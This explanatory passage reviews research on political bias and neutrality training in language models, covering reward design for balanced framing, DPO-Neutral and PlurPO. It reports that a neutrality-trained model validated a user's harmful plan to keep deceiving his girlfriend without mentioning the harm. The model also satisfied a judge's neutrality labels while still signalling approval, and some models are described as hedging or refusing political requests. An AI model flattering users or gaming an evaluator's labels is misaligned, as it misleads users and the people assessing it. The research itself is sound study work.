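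For training, Phan and colleagues took about 500 political topics from Wikipedia's list of controversial issues and used two kinds of prompt. Half asked how good or bad a left-wing or right-wing position was, and the model earned reward for answering fully and lost it for hedging or refusing. The other half said only "Tell me about" the topic. For these, Gemini 3.1 Pro had written two reference answers in advance, one while posing as a secret left-wing activist and one as a secret right-wing activist. Both had to seem neutral and avoid false claims. A judge placed the model's answer on a five-point scale between them and also rated its helpfulness, and the reward was the product of the two scores:

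| Framing | Broken answer | Fence-sitting | Substantive answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midway between the references | 0 | 4 | 12 |
| Slightly slanted | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Strongly slanted | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Multiplying the scores discourages evasion because a balanced but empty answer scores lower than a useful one with a slight slant, though it still scores higher than a useful one with a strong slant.

The researchers trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, with reinforcement learning on about 1,000 prompts. No human rated anything.

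| Model | Balanced framing | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% |

The comparison with the larger models favours the trained model, because its training used prompts very like some of those in the test and rewarded it under the same list of techniques. Its result on Anthropic's paired requests is better evidence, because those requests look quite different from the training prompts. Its score on them rose from 82 to 98 percent, above every other model tested. It also had the best average on the researchers' own test under each of four judge models, although its framing score fell to 45.2 percent when DeepSeek was the judge.

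Training also had effects the researchers had not aimed for. On the forced-choice test of policy proposals, the model's score moved from −8.1 to −5.0, closer to the centre but still on the Democratic side. In another forced-choice test, the model traded off the lives of people with different political orientations. Before training, the value it placed on their lives differed from the value it placed on a moderate's life by a factor of about 28 on average. After training, the factor was about 5.

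The model became more helpful as its lean shrank, which is evidence against Hagendorff's argument, at least for helpfulness. Phan and colleagues did not report whether the model stayed as honest or as harmless. It no longer refused any political requests, which might concern people worried about propaganda.

The hardest question about the method is who chooses the pairs. Matching Obama with Reagan is uncontroversial, but the list also matches Hasan Piker, a left-wing streamer, with Nick Fuentes, a white nationalist, and systemic racism with rugged individualism. A model that criticised Fuentes more harshly than Piker would lose marks, though many people would say the harsher criticism was right. The reference answers raise a similar problem, because the trained model learns to treat the midpoint between Gemini's two activists as balance. Phan and colleagues accept that any slant in the references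 would pass into the model. They tested only single exchanges about American and Western politics.

Their scores for older models offer an outside check on OpenAI's claims. Framing was more balanced in GPT-5 (42.6 percent) than in o3 (34.7 percent) or GPT-4o (28.4 percent), which agrees with OpenAI's own result. But the score fell to 31.9 percent in GPT-5.1 and has only partly recovered in GPT-5.5, so a gain in neutrality in one release may not last into the next.

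### Training a model never to take a stance

A simpler approach would be to reward a model for having no opinion. Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* as a comparison for their own method. They studied personal advice, where models tend to approve of whatever the user has done, so their results apply to politics only by analogy.

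The researchers used two sets of prompts, one of general requests for advice with human-written replies and one of statements from users who intended to do something harmful. Qwen3-8B wrote ten answers to each training prompt, five normally and five under an instruction to neither endorse nor criticise. GPT-5 mini labelled each answer as explicitly endorsing the user's action, implicitly endorsing it, staying neutral or criticising it. The researchers paired neutral answers with the others, marked the neutral ones as preferred, and trained the model with DPO for three rounds. They call the result DPO-Neutral.

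In the table, an explicit stance means open endorsement or criticism. PlurPO is the researchers' own method.

| Answers from | Advice: neutral | Advice: explicit stance | Harmful plans: neutral | Harmful plans: explicit stance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 9.5% | 38.3% | – | – |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 3.9% | 11.5% | 32.6% | 15.7% |
| DPO-Neutral | 45.4% | 7.8% | 96.1% | 0.6% |
| PlurPO | 5.6% | 28.2% | 10.0% | 85.5% |

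The experiment is direct evidence that preference training can make a model avoid taking sides when the comparisons consistently reward it. The experiments by Bhatia and colleagues had not settled that case. But the preferences came from an AI judge applying a rule, so the result does not show that human raters prefer responses that avoid taking sides.

DPO-Neutral behaved badly with users who described harmful plans. One user wrote that he did not really love his girlfriend and had cheated on her the previous weekend. DPO-Neutral replied that his feelings were valid and that the situation did not define his worth, without mentioning the girlfriend. In evaluations by other judge models, DPO-Neutral accepted users' framing and validated their emotions much more often than the PlurPO model did.

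The training succeeded by the first judge's labels. On harmful plans, the share of answers that were neither neutral nor explicit, and so must have been implicit endorsements, fell from roughly 52 percent to 3 percent. The model had learned to give answers the judge counted as neutral, but they still expressed sympathy for the user, and a reply that comforts someone without mentioning the harm can easily sound like approval. In a political case, a restaurant owner might write that he pays his waiters less than the legal minimum and that they seem happy. A reply that only acknowledged the pressures of running a restaurant would take no stance on the minimum wage, but the owner could reasonably read it as permission.

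### What neutrality costs

Anthropic's instructions for Claude made its answers to ordinary political requests more balanced but less helpful. The claude.ai website adds these published instructions, which include guidance on even-handedness, to every conversation. Software that connects to Claude directly does not receive them. Phan and colleagues tested Opus 4.7 with and without the instructions. With them, its score for balanced framing rose from 39.3 to 50.8 percent and its helpfulness fell from 64.3 to 52.4 percent, so the average of the two barely changed. Many answers that had been fully helpful became partly helpful. Because of these differences, an audit through direct access may not describe how Claude behaves on the website.

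Losing some of that helpfulness may be justified. Forethought's *What should go in a model spec?* gives the example of a journalist who sympathises with a group of activists and gives them more space and a kinder framing. The activists might be wrong, and readers would have good reason to trust journalism less. The same reasoning applies to a model that millions of people consult about an election.

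The case for even-handedness is much weaker when someone wants advice about their own life. A voter can weigh a balanced answer about the minimum wage against their own values without the model's opinion, but a person who is about to hurt somebody needs to hear that it is a bad idea. Developers could in principle train for restraint on political questions and candour on personal ones. But training on one kind of question tends to affect answers to others, as when tuning left Llama cautious even about how to cook a steak. The line between the two kinds is also not always clear. For example, a woman who asks whether she should have an abortion is asking a personal question about a political subject.

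The conflict seems partly avoidable, since consistency training raised both scores at once. It did so by making the model argue each side fully on request, which helps a user who wants arguments but would not help one who wants a verdict.

### Remedies

Recruiting more representative raters would address the complaint that raters are too liberal. It would remove one source of lean and give developers a defensible account of whose preferences they used. But training would still magnify the majority view, as in the earlier calculation for abortion. To make a model neutral, developers would have to score agreement between opposing groups as well as count choices.

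The public can take part earlier, by helping to write the rules. OpenAI says that some of its September 2025 changes to the Model Spec drew on public input. Phan and colleagues suggest citizens' assemblies, in which a small, randomly chosen group deliberates and recommends policy, and point out that such a group might not settle on the midpoint of an issue. They also mention simulating an assembly with language models, which would be much cheaper but would again raise the question of what those models had learned from their own training.

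PlurPO builds several perspectives into training. The model lists people whom the user's action would affect, keeps the three most relevant, and predicts whether each of them, and the user, would veto an answer. Training favors answers that all of them would accept over answers that any of them would veto. When Qwen3-8B gave an explicit verdict on a harmful plan, it endorsed the plan 52 percent of the time before this training and 3 percent after. On general advice, its endorsement rate fell from 83 percent to 49 percent, almost exactly the rate among people.

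The method needs many generations for each prompt, and on one dataset it made the model more likely to blame users who had done nothing wrong. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also warn that the simulated people may be stereotypes. That would matter even more in politics, where a model would have to predict what conservatives and liberals could accept. A veto may also be the wrong rule for politics. When the researchers first tried the method on Llama 3.1 8B, the simulated people vetoed every answer, so the model had nothing to learn from. Committed opponents on abortion might also veto every answer. Stray and colleagues proposed a standard of highest equal approval, which would still produce a choice because it ranks the available answers and does not require anyone to be satisfied.

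Letting users choose a model's political viewpoint avoids the need for one definition of neutrality. OpenAI's rules already partly allow this, and a user who asks for a libertarian view of the minimum wage knows what kind of answer to expect. But people may choose a model that agrees with them and then forget they chose it. Many users also never change a setting, so the developer still has to decide how the model answers them.
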